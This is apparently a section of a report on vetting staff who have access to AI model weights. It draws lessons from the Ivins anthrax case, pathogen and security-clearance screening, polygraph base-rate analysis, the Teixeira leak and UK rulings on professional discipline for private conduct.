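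The scientific evidence against Ivins was weaker than the FBI had claimed. In February 2011 a committee of the US National Research Council agreed that the FBI had correctly identified the anthrax strain, but found that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from (National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011)). The committee's chair, Alice Gast, told the Associated Press (2011) that the evidence was consistent with the FBI's conclusions "but not as definitive as stated". The FBI replied that it had also relied on traditional detective work. Lessons about vetting drawn from the Ivins case therefore depend on an official conclusion that the committee did not contradict but no jury has examined.

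A month later, a second group, the Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel, reported its findings. Royce Lamberth, a federal chief judge, had authorised it to study Ivins's sealed psychiatric records. Good Morning America quoted the panel as finding a "significant and lengthy history of psychological disturbance". Lawfare reported that the panel concluded this history should have prevented Ivins from getting a security clearance or working with dangerous pathogens.

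The Army laboratory never learned of the history, because Ivins left it off his medical forms and background investigators did not follow up the clues he did give (CBS News' *Panel*). One apparent clue was the question marks he put beside some of the questions on a form in 1987, according to emptywheel's blog post *New Standard for Justice* (2011). The authorities had therefore asked about his health, but no investigator telephoned anyone about an odd answer.

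Vetting did not catch Ivins after the 2001 anthrax letters either. The Army gave him a security clearance in September 2004 and required no periodic reinvestigation until 2009, according to an Army spokeswoman cited by CBS News. It withdrew his access to the anthrax strain used in the attacks in November 2007, after the FBI had raided his house. He lost access to all laboratories only in March 2008, after he failed to report an accident immediately.

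The panel had the advantage of hindsight, and emptywheel objected that its chair, the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff, had been a consultant to the FBI's investigation. According to Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), none of the panel's members believed that a profile of the typical bioterrorist exists, a narrower position than the headlines suggested. The panel found that one man's history should have excluded him, but that finding does not establish how a laboratory should handle other applicants who have had psychiatric treatment.

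### The FBI's security risk assessment

Before 2001, US rules on dangerous pathogens mainly covered shipping. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 and a bioterrorism act of 2002 extended them to the people who handle the pathogens. The rules apply to "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the government lists as potentially severe threats to people, animals or plants. Anyone who needs unescorted access to a select agent must first pass an FBI security risk assessment.

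NSABB's *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) sets out how the assessment worked at the time. (NSABB is the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government.) Applicants give fingerprints and answer questions about crime, drugs, mental health and military discharge. The FBI then searches criminal, terrorism and immigration databases for evidence that the applicant is a "restricted person", which means someone who:

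- faces an indictment, or has a conviction, for a crime that carries more than a year in prison;
- is a fugitive from justice;
- unlawfully uses a controlled drug;
- is in the United States illegally;
- has a formal ruling against them as a "mental defective", the statute's term, or a past commitment to a mental institution;
- is a national of a country that has repeatedly supported international terrorism, unless they are a permanent US resident;
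- left the US armed forces with a dishonourable discharge.

The government may also limit or deny access, where it considers this appropriate, if a federal agency reasonably suspects an applicant of a terrorist crime, of knowing involvement with a violent organisation or of being an agent of a foreign power (U.S. Code). The foreign-agent ground is the most relevant to a planted insider, but it applies only if an agency already suspects the person.

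In 2009, approval to handle dangerous pathogens lasted five years. Between renewals, the FBI received an automatic notice when police arrested and fingerprinted an approved person, and it had begun checking names against databases about every six months. The nuclear regulator did not propose a similar arrest alert for power companies until 2026.

The assessment does not cover most of private life, including debts, relationships, foreign friends, travel and second jobs, and nobody interviews referees. It also involves little judgement. The FBI checks applicants against a fixed list, whereas a nuclear plant's reviewing official weighs the whole record. Applicants can therefore largely predict the result, and two laboratories cannot reach opposite decisions on the same criminal record.

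The disadvantage is that the rules are rigid. A conviction at 20 still bars a scientist at 60, whatever the circumstances, and in 2009 an appeal could only correct factual errors. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009), written by a second National Academies committee, recommended keeping the assessment but letting appeals consider the circumstances of an offence. The committee thought that weighing circumstances in every case would make a slow process slower, and that considering them only on appeal would be enough because so few people were refused.

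By 2009 the government had refused only 192 of the 31,349 applications it had processed, or about 0.6 percent. Of those refused, 58 people appealed and 22 won. Since an appeal could only correct a factual error, at least one refusal in nine was a mistake. An AI company that screened staff against databases should expect some similar errors, and it would need an appeals process to find them.

The figures for 2024 are similar. The Federal Select Agent Program, which two government departments run, granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals. The FBI identified 18 restricted persons that year, seven of them because of their immigration status. At the end of the year, 8,902 people had approval.

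### The 2009 debate over a national programme

After the FBI named Ivins, officials considered much stricter vetting. Some federal laboratories already had personnel reliability programmes modelled on those for nuclear and chemical weapons. These could include interviews with referees, a review of complete medical records, psychological and drug tests, credit checks and polygraph examinations. The government asked NSABB how to improve the reliability of people with access to select agents. In May 2009, the board advised against making such a programme compulsory nationwide, although it would let institutions set up their own.

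NSABB's main reason was missing evidence. It had listed the qualities it wanted in a scientist, such as emotional stability, sound judgement and freedom from vulnerability to coercion. Some proved extremely hard to measure, and it was unclear whether people who lacked them were more dangerous. The board then went through the usual checks and found little evidence that any of them would identify an insider threat:

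| Check | NSABB's assessment |
|---|---|
| Psychological tests | Good at finding major disorders, poor at subtler problems, and close to useless for finding malicious intent |
| Security clearance | Finds debts, affairs and foreign contacts, but none of these shows that a person would give in to coercion |
| Credit check | No objective way to turn the result into a measure of reliability |
| Medical examination | Useful for safety, with no evidence that it protects against insiders |

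Credit checks illustrate the difficulty because laboratories employ both graduate students with large loans and tenured professors, and the same debt means different things for each. AI companies have a comparable spread, from recent graduates to engineers with millions in shares. The National Research Council also cited a Defense Department analysis of about 170 Americans who spied between 1947 and 2007. Money was the sole motive for 74 percent of those who began in the 1980s, but for only 7 percent of those who began from 1990 onwards. The 7 percent figure represents one person, so it is weak evidence of a trend, but it hardly supports centring a screening programme on debt.

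The committee's strongest argument was that when dangerous people are very rare, even a good test mostly flags harmless ones. Suppose that nine of the 8,902 people with approval in 2024 were dangerous, and that a test caught 80 percent of them while wrongly flagging 5 percent of everyone else. It would catch about seven dangerous people, miss two, and flag about 445 harmless ones. A stricter pass mark would catch more of the nine but also flag more harmless people. No known test for malicious intent is nearly that accurate.

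The committee also saw little reason to screen for mental illness in the research on terrorists, since studies it cited found that mental illness was no more common among imprisoned terrorists than in the general population. If the FBI was right about Ivins, he was an exception. A psychiatric screen designed around him might miss an ideologically motivated attacker with no mental illness and exclude scientists whose illness poses no danger.

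NSABB also argued that pathogens are unsuited to controls designed for nuclear material. Most occur in nature, so a terrorist may not need a laboratory's stock. They also grow, so a thief can take a tiny sample without visibly reducing the inventory. Model weights can likewise be stolen without removing the original, but they do not occur in nature. Guarding them could therefore remove a much larger share of the danger than guarding a laboratory's pathogens does. This makes the case for access controls stronger at an AI company, although it does not make personality tests more accurate.

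One of NSABB's supporting arguments was weak. The board took the refusal rate of under 1 percent as a sign that universities were already filtering out unsuitable people before they applied. The National Research Council pointed out that an assessment that was too lenient could produce the same rate. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without knowing how many dangerous people apply.

NSABB had also not been briefed on the most relevant evidence, what the anthrax investigation had revealed about personnel reliability. The behavioural panel did not publish its findings until almost two years later. Learning of the omissions on Ivins's forms might have led the board to put more weight on checking what applicants disclose, but it would not have supplied the missing evidence about psychological tests, since one case cannot show how many harmless scientists a test would exclude.

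Both bodies preferred supervision inside the laboratory. NSABB wanted laboratory heads to know their staff well enough to notice a change, and employers to telephone previous supervisors instead of relying on letters. The National Research Council cited research showing that attackers rarely act without warning and that colleagues can learn to recognise the signs. It also warned that formal screening can make managers complacent enough to drop precautions that were working. Unlike NSABB, the council's committee did not explicitly reject a national programme, but it found no test that could reliably keep a future terrorist out of the laboratory.

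Neither body had shown that attentive management prevents attacks. NSABB relied largely on the opinions of people it consulted, many of whom ran or worked in the laboratories that would have borne the burden of stricter rules. It asked institutions that adopted stricter programmes to monitor their costs and effects, so that a later decision could be based on data.

### The 2012 suitability rules

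In 2012 the government took a middle course with new rules that put the most dangerous agents into a top category, Tier 1, and added duties only for institutions that hold them. These institutions must assess each person's suitability before giving access and continue to assess it afterwards. They must also have procedures for staff to report their own problems and those they notice in colleagues. These duties add to the FBI's assessment and don't replace it.

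A separate top tier addressed one of NSABB's complaints, that the same strict controls applied to agents that varied widely in danger. An AI company could similarly apply light rules to older models and strict ones to its most capable unreleased model.

The 2012 rules let each institution design its own suitability assessment, without establishing which assessments work. A university may rely on references and an interview, while a federal laboratory adds psychological tests. This flexibility suits laboratories of different sizes, but it makes decisions less predictable than they are under the FBI's list. A scientist with a history of depression can work out whether the FBI will refuse her, but she may be unable to tell how a particular university will judge her suitability.

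Reports by colleagues resemble the behavioural observation that nuclear plants require, but NSABB had recommended using them more gently. It expected most worrying behaviour to be temporary and caused by something like a divorce or a death in the family. It wanted scientists in that position to be able to give up access for a while and return without stigma. The board also wanted protection against malicious reports and a clear way for students to report concerns about a senior professor, since they might be afraid to speak up.

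The National Research Council described a system for airline pilots that is based on the same idea. A pilot who thinks a colleague is too stressed to fly can go to a committee of trained volunteers from the pilots' union. The committee keeps no written records, is independent of management and can refer the colleague to a mental health professional. Airlines support the system because it saves them money.

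Such secrecy encourages people to come forward, but it would be a poor way to handle a suspected theft. The National Research Council committee recognised that reporting systems designed for safety work less well as the conduct reported gets closer to crime. An AI company might therefore need two channels. One would let an exhausted engineer hand back her access for a month without explaining herself to the security team. The other would take reports of suspicious copying, which the company would have to investigate and document.

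### Mental health questions and treatment

Whether psychiatric screening makes people avoid treatment depends on what the employer asks. Critics argue that it does, and that it leaves a laboratory with staff who are just as ill and getting no help. The FBI's assessment gives scientists no reason to avoid a therapist. According to the National Research Council, it does not exclude people because they have depression or bipolar disorder, are in voluntary treatment, or once went into hospital voluntarily.

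The committee found at public consultations that many scientists misunderstood the mental health bar. The phrase "mental defective" on the application form must have added to the confusion, and NSABB recommended printing the legal definition on the form. A rule can deter people who misunderstand it as easily as those who understand it, and a clearer form is a simple fix.

The argument is stronger against programmes that review complete medical records and against suitability assessments with no published criteria, because a visit to a psychiatrist then creates a record that someone may later hold against the patient. Ivins's case supports a related worry, that people will conceal treatment, since he left his psychiatric history off his forms. Staff who conceal treatment may still get better, but their employer does not learn about their condition.

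The consequences of answering a vetting question honestly probably matter more than the question itself. Participants at NSABB's public meeting said that people who lose access for reasons unrelated to security should be reassigned rather than dismissed. They noted that even reassignment can badly damage the career of a graduate student whose project depends on the pathogen. According to the National Research Council committee, standard practice in industry is to return people to safety-sensitive jobs after treatment. One participant at the NSABB meeting also saw a security benefit in disclosure, because a secret is harder to use for blackmail if the employer already knows it.

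Neither NSABB nor the National Research Council committee reported how many scientists had avoided or hidden treatment because of vetting. The deterrent effect is plausible but unmeasured in this field. Measuring it would require comparing how often staff sought help before and after the new questions were introduced, preferably with similar laboratories that did not ask them as a comparison group. AI companies could do this with anonymous figures from their counselling services, provided the figures never reached the people who decide on access.

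### Burdens on research

NSABB also feared that heavy vetting would drive scientists away. It argued that talented young researchers can choose other fields, and that research might leave universities or the country. With fewer scientists working on vaccines and treatments, the vetting could end up reducing security. NSABB added that isolating pathogen researchers from other scientists might increase the risk from insiders.

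The evidence that stricter rules burden laboratories came mostly from the people who ran them. Some at the public meeting said that facilities with stricter rules had found it harder to recruit, and one described his organisation's programme as a "culture shock" for newcomers. These accounts are first-hand, but they include no numbers, and the speakers had an interest in avoiding new rules. Laboratories that had tried a two-person rule also complained that it took a lot of staff time, a particular problem for small groups.

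Later figures show no collapse in registrations. At the end of 2024, twelve years after the suitability rules, 230 institutions were registered with the Federal Select Agent Program, four more than a year earlier. Three withdrew during the year, all because they no longer needed the agents, according to the programme. However, these totals cover every listed agent, not only Tier 1, and leave out students who chose another subject without applying. They also do not separate the effect of vetting from that of research funding, inspections or paperwork.

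The benefits are just as hard to measure. According to the programme, work in regulated laboratories since 2003 has caused no staff deaths and no reported illness among the public. That record mainly concerns accidents. Insider attacks were so rare before the rules that two decades without one would be unsurprising even if the vetting had no effect.

AI companies could measure how many people vetting deters more easily than pathogen laboratories can, because they recruit far more often. They could record how many candidates withdraw after learning about the vetting, and how many employees turn down a job with access to weights but stay at the company. They would need to count foreign candidates separately, because immigration and export rules may deter them regardless of the company's vetting.

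## US security clearances and the polygraph

The US government clears far more people for access to classified information than it approves to handle dangerous pathogens. More than a million employees at 12,000 private facilities hold clearances, according to *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting*, a page from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). Unlike the SL5 draft, the clearance system has detailed published criteria for deciding who passes. Some agencies also use the polygraph, and research on that test has shown how hard it is to find a few spies among thousands of loyal employees.

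### From questionnaire to decision

A clearance makes a person eligible to see government information up to a certain level. Disclosing Confidential information could damage national security, disclosing Secret information could seriously damage it, and disclosing Top Secret information could do "exceptionally grave damage". Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues explain in *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a RAND guide for applicants, that people cannot apply on their own; a government agency must sponsor them, usually after a conditional job offer.

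The applicant then completes the SF-86 questionnaire, which covers matters such as past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and police records. The agency checks the applicant's identity, citizenship and credit, and searches law enforcement databases. Some agencies grant an interim clearance at this point, which they can withdraw at any time.

Next, an investigator verifies the answers, searches further records and, for the more sensitive jobs, interviews the applicant, referees and other contacts. The investigator compiles the file, and a trained adjudicator at the sponsoring agency decides whether to grant the clearance. Some agencies also require a polygraph, medical or psychological examination.

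People with a security clearance may read classified information at their level only if they also have a "need to know", meaning that their job requires that specific information. An AI company could apply the same rule. Vetting would make a researcher eligible to handle weights, but she would get access only to the models her project used.

### The thirteen guidelines

Adjudicators apply the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (SEAD 4, 2017), issued by the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees clearance policy across the government as Security Executive Agent. Each of the thirteen guidelines explains a concern, then lists conduct that may disqualify a person and conditions that may mitigate the concern. The table gives one example of each.

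| Guideline | May disqualify | May mitigate |
|---|---|---|
| A. Allegiance | Advocating sabotage or espionage against the US | Brief involvement out of curiosity or academic interest |
| B. Foreign influence | Contacts abroad that raise the risk of pressure | Contact too casual and rare to create much risk |
| C. Foreign preference | Failing to report a foreign passport | Dual citizenship from birth, with no sign of preference |
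| D. Sexual behaviour | Behaviour that exposes the person to coercion | Behaviour that no longer gives anyone leverage |
| E. Personal conduct | Deliberately leaving facts off a security form | Correcting the form before anyone raises the omission |
| F. Finances | Unpaid debts or unexplained wealth | Debts from illness or job loss, handled responsibly |
| G. Alcohol | Drink-driving | An established pattern of abstinence or reduced drinking |
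| H. Drugs | Illegal drug use | Abstinence and a signed promise to continue it |
| I. Psychological conditions | A professional opinion that a condition may impair judgement | A controllable condition and consistent treatment |
| J. Crime | Evidence of a crime, even without a charge | Restitution, or a good work record since |
| K. Protected information | Viewing material without a need to know | An accidental breach, promptly reported |
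| L. Outside activities | Work for a foreign government or organisation | Giving up the work when told that it conflicts |
| M. Computer use | Entering a system without authority | Minor misuse solely to work more efficiently |

The stated concerns link personal conduct to security risk, which the SL5 draft does not do. Debt counts because someone who is overextended may break the law to raise money. Sexual behaviour counts if it is criminal, shows poor judgement or exposes the person to blackmail, but an adjudicator may treat strictly private, consensual and discreet behaviour as harmless. The loyalty criterion is harder to confine to conduct because it extends to "sympathy" with certain people and groups. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer lost his clearance under earlier loyalty rules in 1954.

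SEAD 4 would help with the case of the imaginary researcher who had gambling debts and a brother in a foreign ministry when she applied for a SenL-5 job. An adjudicator would ask whether she had hidden her losses or borrowed to keep gambling, and whether she was now repaying her creditors and getting counselling. The adjudicator would also consider her brother's country and position, and how likely she was to have to choose between his interests and those of the United States. She could prepare evidence on all these points but still could not predict the result with confidence.

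Adjudicators consider the whole person, including how serious and recent the conduct was, the person's age at the time, and whether the conduct is likely to recur. They must resolve any remaining doubt "in favor of the national security". An applicant can therefore be denied a clearance without proof that she is a risk. Walsh and colleagues add that one agency may accept a risk that another rejects, because their missions differ.

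A few rules leave less discretion. No agency may clear a current unlawful user of controlled drugs or waive this rule. Refusing to cooperate or answer truthfully also normally ends the application. An adjudicator may not draw a negative inference solely from mental health counselling, though a voluntary stay in hospital can still raise a concern. This protection is clearer than anything in the pathogen rules on suitability.

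An adjudicator can also grant a clearance with conditions, such as extra monitoring, narrower access or regular financial statements. AI companies could use this option for a good engineer with a manageable problem.

Someone who is denied a clearance or loses one may seek review under the procedures in an executive order, and Walsh and colleagues note that the details vary by agency. SEAD 4 itself creates no right enforceable in court, and the agency remains responsible for the final decision. As with nuclear workers, largely the same institution that made the original decision reviews it.

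### What clearance holders must report

SEAD 3, a companion directive from the Security Executive Agent (2017), lists what people must report once they have a clearance. Everyone must submit an itinerary for private foreign travel and normally get approval before leaving. They must report any unofficial contact with a suspected foreign intelligence service and any continuing relationship with a foreign national that involves affection, obligation or intimacy. They must also report colleagues for conduct such as unexplained wealth, drug misuse or unwillingness to follow security rules.

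People with Secret clearances must also report their arrests, bankruptcies, debts more than 120 days overdue, and treatment for alcohol or drug problems. They must report attempts to blackmail them or coax classified information out of them, and approaches from journalists seeking such information. People with Top Secret clearances must report all of this, along with foreign property, bank accounts and business interests, marriages, new live-in partners, and any unusual gain of $10,000 or more.

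If similar duties had applied to Alfozan at OpenAI, he would have had to report several of the facts that later attracted attention. He would have had to disclose his role at the Saudi venture capital firm and submit his flight to Riyadh for approval. His frequent messages with a member of the royal family would probably have counted as a reportable relationship.

The foreign-contact rule's weakest point is its scope. Besides close relationships, it covers "any contact with a foreign national that involves the exchange of personal information", yet it exempts limited or casual public contact. *Has the Definition of a Reportable Foreign Contact Changed* (2019), an article in the trade publication ClearanceJobs, questioned whether anyone could report every such contact, and whether the volume of reports might make the few that matter hard to find. It also complained that the SF-86 used different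 wording, so clearance holders did not know which instructions to follow. A separate ClearanceJobs article asked whether a business card with a direct telephone line and email address would count as personal information.

This definition would be an even greater problem for AI companies. SEAD 3 treats everyone who is not a US citizen or national as a foreign national, including permanent residents, so researchers at an international company would have to report friendships with many of their colleagues. Staff with valuable shares might also exceed the $10,000 threshold whenever they sold some. A company would need a narrower definition of reportable contacts and an exemption for income from its own shares.

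These rules have applied to private companies with classified contracts since February 2021. According to DCSA, officials and industry recognised early on that contractors would struggle to enter thousands of travel reports one at a time. An AI company that required travel notices would also need staff to read them.

### Continuous vetting

Clearance holders used to undergo a new investigation every five to ten years. The government is replacing those investigations with continuous vetting, in which computers regularly check each person against databases. Walsh and colleagues list seven categories of data: terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, crime, credit, public records, and agency-specific information. The checks vary with the risk of the job. The government has now enrolled all its employees, contractors and service members, and they must complete an updated questionnaire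 every five years.

The main advantage of continuous vetting is that officials can learn of an arrest or a large unpaid debt without waiting years for the next review. Under SEAD 4, the adjudicator then considers whether the holder reported the problem voluntarily, answered questions truthfully and sought help. A debt that the holder disclosed and began repaying may have no effect on their clearance.

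But databases contain only recorded events. Neither private messages with a foreign official nor a growing grievance against an employer would normally appear in any of the seven categories, so continuous vetting still depends on what people report about themselves and their colleagues.

### Jack Teixeira

Jack Teixeira, a computer specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, leaked classified documents on Discord, a social media platform. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, and a court later convicted him. Between the arrest and the conviction, the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) traced how officials and colleagues had dealt with earlier warning signs.

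The background investigation had turned up some negative information about him. Adjudicators weighed it with the rest of his record and approved him for Top Secret material in June 2021. They told his unit about the approval but, as was usual, not about the negative information. The inspector general found indications that he could have been subject to enhanced monitoring, and thought the unit might have reacted faster to his later behaviour if it had known about the information.

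In July or August 2022, a colleague saw Teixeira viewing intelligence material that his job did not require. On 15 September a colleague saw him copying from such material onto a note. Someone told him to shred the note, but nobody checked what he had written or whether he destroyed it. In October he gave suspiciously well-informed answers at a briefing, and his superiors ordered him to stop his research. In January 2023 a colleague again saw him viewing material unrelated to his job.

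Jack Teixeira's supervisors recorded three of the four incidents in memoranda, but security officials received only a heavily softened account. According to the inspector general, three people who understood their duty to report deliberately withheld the details. Some members of the unit feared that security officials might "overreact". Others mistakenly thought the rules only required them to tell a supervisor. The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, according to CBS News' *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed"*.

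Proper reports would have shortened the leak but not prevented it. The FBI believed that Teixeira had begun posting secrets by February 2022, months before anyone noticed his browsing. The inspector general estimated that earlier action might have ended the disclosures several months sooner.

Narrower access could have done more to prevent Teixeira's leak. His job was to maintain the classified network, which did not require reading the intelligence on it. At night he could work unsupervised for hours, and nobody monitored what he printed. Similarly, infrastructure engineers at an AI company can keep storage systems running without being able to read the model weights, if the company encrypts the weights and keeps the keys elsewhere.

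It is harder to say whether the adjudicators made a mistake in 2021. They may have cleared many people with similar files who never leaked anything, and the inspector general's summary gives no count. Sharing every negative finding with supervisors would also spread private information widely. An AI company could avoid that by having its security team log more of an employee's activity on sensitive systems without telling their manager why.

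### The 2003 polygraph study

A polygraph records physical responses such as heart rate while an examiner asks questions. The examiner infers from the charts whether the person is lying. By the early 2000s, eleven federal agencies used the test to screen employees. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence for this use, with particular attention to the Department of Energy's laboratories.

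The council's committee found that a polygraph could distinguish lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection" when the questions concerned a specific event and the subject had no training in beating the test. It drew on 57 studies, most of them based on mock crimes. Screening is harder because the examiner does not know what the person might be hiding. Even honest employees may wonder whether a minor slip counts when they are asked if they have ever revealed classified information. The committee concluded that screening was almost certainly less accurate than tests about specific events.

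To show what would happen even with a good test, the National Research Council's committee imagined 10,000 employees, including 10 spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which was generous, since the median it found in 52 sets of laboratory results was 0.86. The index can be read as the chance that the test rates a randomly chosen liar as more suspicious than a randomly chosen truthful person, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

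| Setting of the test | Spies flagged | Loyal employees flagged | Spies who pass | Spies among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Lenient, to spare loyal employees | 2 | 39 | 8 | 4.9% |

The lenient setting misses eight of the ten spies, even though it classifies more than 99.5 percent of employees correctly. A test that passed everyone would be right about 99.9 percent of the time, so a high overall success rate is almost no evidence that a screen catches rare offenders.

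The rarity of spies, known as the base rate, matters more than the test's accuracy or its setting. The number of innocent people flagged for each guilty person caught is:

(innocent people ÷ guilty people) × (share of innocent people flagged ÷ share of guilty people caught)

At the strict setting, the test flags 16 percent of loyal employees and 80 percent of spies. With 999 loyal employees for every spy, it produces about 200 false accusations for each spy caught. If police gave the same test to suspects, half of whom were guilty, it would produce one false accusation for every five guilty people caught. A polygraph can therefore be useful in a criminal investigation and still be a poor way to screen a workforce.

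The committee also found some evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups, and truthful people whom others already suspect, may react to the test as a liar would. At an AI company, an engineer from a country that security staff associate with espionage could therefore be at greater risk of being wrongly judged deceptive. The committee also worried that people could learn to control their responses and pass. A foreign intelligence service has the motive and the resources to train its agents to do this.

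The National Research Council committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to rely on for screening federal employees. It said that if agencies used the test anyway, a failure should lead only to further investigation. Agencies had not always done this. The committee cited a 2002 commission under William Webster, a former FBI director, which reported that the CIA had once left several hundred polygraph cases unresolved and effectively suspended the officers involved, some for years.

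SEAD 4 now forbids agencies from penalising someone solely because of an examiner's reading of the polygraph charts. But refusing to take an authorised test normally leads to an unfavourable clearance decision.

### An illustrative screen of 2,000 staff

The same arithmetic applies to any screen, including an interview or software that flags unusual behaviour. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an AI company has 2,000 staff, two of whom would steal model weights if they could. A screen catches 80 percent of such people and wrongly flags 10 percent of everyone else.

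On average, the screen finds 1.6 of the two bad actors and flags about 200 innocent people, so fewer than 1 percent of those flagged are bad actors. The company could then put everyone flagged through a second stage that catches 80 percent of the bad actors among them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the innocent. Alternatively, it could cut the number of people with access to weights to 50, the number RAND's SL3 allows to work directly with the weights.

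| Approach | Bad actors flagged | Innocent people flagged | Bad actors among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screen of 2,000 staff | 1.6 | 200 | 0.8% |
| Two independent stages | 1.3 | 10 | 11% |
| One screen of the 50 with access | 0.04 | 5 | 0.8% |

The second stage clears about 190 innocent people, but it also gives the two bad actors another chance to pass, which raises the probability that at least one escapes detection from 36 to 59 percent. About eight of every nine people still under suspicion are innocent, so the company would need more evidence before dismissing anyone.

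If the company limits access to the 50 people, and bad actors are as common among them as among all staff, the expected number of bad actors with access falls from 2 to 0.05 before the company screens anyone. Screening the 50 produces only five false alarms, though each positive result is as likely to be false as before. The committee made the same point about the Webster commission's proposal to test only staff in the most sensitive positions, which would reduce the total number of false alarms without making any single result more trustworthy.

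The results depend heavily on how many AI staff would steal weights, which nobody knows. If there were 20 bad actors instead of two, about 7 percent of the people flagged by the first screen would be guilty. If there were none, everyone flagged would be innocent. The error rates are also optimistic. Even under the committee's generous assumption about polygraph accuracy, catching 80 percent of spies meant wrongly flagging 16 percent of loyal employees.

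The two stages' errors must also be independent, which is unlikely if both stages respond to the same things. An employee with many relatives abroad might worry both the database analyst and the interviewer, and a well-prepared agent might satisfy them both. If the second stage wrongly flagged half of the 200 innocent people instead of 5 percent, about 100 would remain under suspicion. The National Research Council found no serious research on combining several screens in this way.

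The 50 people with access may be riskier than average, because a foreign service would concentrate its recruiting on them. At ten times the average rate, the expected number of bad actors among them would be 0.5, still a quarter of the original two. The calculation also assumes that the other 1,950 people cannot reach the weights. An overlooked emergency account, or permission to edit the code that controls access, would make that assumption false.

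### Deterrence and confessions

Defenders of polygraph screening argue that it can be valuable even if it rarely detects a lie. The prospect of a test may deter employees from breaking the rules, discourage unsuitable people from applying, and lead people to confess. The council's committee thought that the polygraph probably had some effect of this kind, and that this might justify using it.

The committee found many anecdotes about confessions but no direct scientific evidence on how useful the test is for this purpose. The Defense Department reported that 290 of 8,784 people who took one type of polygraph examination (3 percent) showed significant reactions or provided substantive information. That figure does not measure how many had done anything serious. Agencies had not decided whether a test succeeded when it uncovered espionage or when it produced any admission, however minor.

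The machine itself may contribute little to the confessions. The committee found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a working polygraph than with an inert device they believe is real. If so, the benefit comes from the belief that lying is futile, which may weaken as people learn about the test's limits.

A polygraph programme that fails few people is tolerable for staff, but it is also a weak detector. After arresting Robert Hanssen, an agent who had spied for about 15 years, the FBI tested about 700 people, and fewer than 1 percent had results it could not resolve. The committee judged that three such tests during Hanssen's career would probably not have exposed him before he did considerable damage. It also worried that many security officials seemed to regard anyone who had passed as cleared of suspicion, which could lead them to relax other precautions.

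Tests can also drive away the people an employer wants. In 2002 a commission on security at the Energy Department's laboratories reported "severe morale problems" and recommended polygraph screening only for staff with the most sensitive access. In 2006–2007 the department cut its programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

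To deter theft, an AI company could tell staff that it logs and reviews every attempt to copy weights. This warning might also deter less over time, but the logs would record what people did, and an innocent employee could use them to clear her name.

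## How lawyers, doctors and teachers are judged for private conduct

Officials who decide on security clearances look at debts, drinking and sexual behaviour because these might put secrets at risk. Professional regulators look at private conduct because it may show that someone is unfit for the work, or because it may damage public confidence in the profession even if the person would still do the job well. Either reason could justify a great deal of prying, so courts in England and California have required a connection between the conduct and the job.

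### Public confidence in the profession

The best-known statement of the confidence ground comes from Bolton v Law Society (1994), an English Court of Appeal case about a solicitor's handling of client money. Sir Thomas Bingham held that the most fundamental purpose of professional discipline is to maintain the profession's reputation, so that clients can trust every solicitor "to the end of the earth". He gave the example of someone who sells a house, often their largest asset, and leaves the money with a solicitor until they buy another. He said such a client is entitled to expect a solicitor whose trustworthiness has never been seriously in question.

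Under this reasoning, a solicitor who commits one serious lapse and would never repeat it may still lose his career, because the penalty protects the profession's reputation. Bingham warned that anyone who showed less than complete integrity must expect severe sanctions. In *Is it time to re-visit Bolton?* (2018), the law firm Kingsley Napley asked whether that approach should be reconsidered, since the Court of Appeal had recently defined lack of integrity in a way that arguably widened its meaning.

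The lapse in Bolton happened at work, so its link to the job was obvious. But the public confidence ground has no natural limit when applied to private life, because a regulator can claim that almost any unpopular behaviour lowers the public's opinion of a profession.

### The Beckwith case

In July 2016 Ryan Beckwith, a partner at the law firm Freshfields Bruckhaus Deringer, had a sexual encounter with a junior colleague from his department at her home. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, brought a case against him at the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal. The SRA also alleged that he had kissed or tried to kiss her at a work event two months earlier, but the tribunal dismissed that allegation, according to 5SAH's *When does a consensual sexual encounter amount to professional misconduct* (2020).

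The tribunal found that his conduct in the encounter itself breached two of the SRA's principles, which required solicitors to act with integrity and to maintain the public's trust. It fined him £35,000 and ordered him to pay £200,000 towards the SRA's costs.

The High Court overturned the tribunal's misconduct finding against Beckwith in November 2020, treating the encounter as consensual. Simmons & Simmons' *Beckwith misconduct finding overturned by the High Court* explains that Beckwith had argued at the tribunal that consent was a central issue, but the tribunal made no express finding on it. The judges accepted that Beckwith had harmed his own reputation. However, the tribunal had given "no explanation" of how he had harmed his reputation as a provider of legal services or that of solicitors in general, according to RollOnFriday's *Beckwith's victorious fightback*.

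Under the judges' test, quoted in Legal Futures' *Beckwith wins appeal*, the two principles apply to private conduct only when it "realistically touches on" the person's practice or the standing of the profession. The conduct must also be "demonstrably relevant" to a standard that the SRA's handbook sets out or necessarily implies. The judges warned regulators that "popular outcry is not proof" that an event falls within their remit.

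The judgment did not put private life out of bounds. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys notes that the court rejected any "hard and fast rule" in either direction and wanted regulators to consider each case individually. If the tribunal had found that Beckwith used his seniority to pressure his colleague, the link to his work would have been much easier to demonstrate. The test also still matters under the SRA's current rules, because the 2019 version kept equivalents of both principles, according to Habel, in *How private is a private life?*

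"The standing of the profession" remains vague, and two tribunals could apply it differently to the same affair. But a regulator must now explain the link between the private conduct and the profession, and point to a standard the person could have known about. An AI company that dismissed an engineer for "conduct unbecoming" without a written rule would not meet the second requirement.

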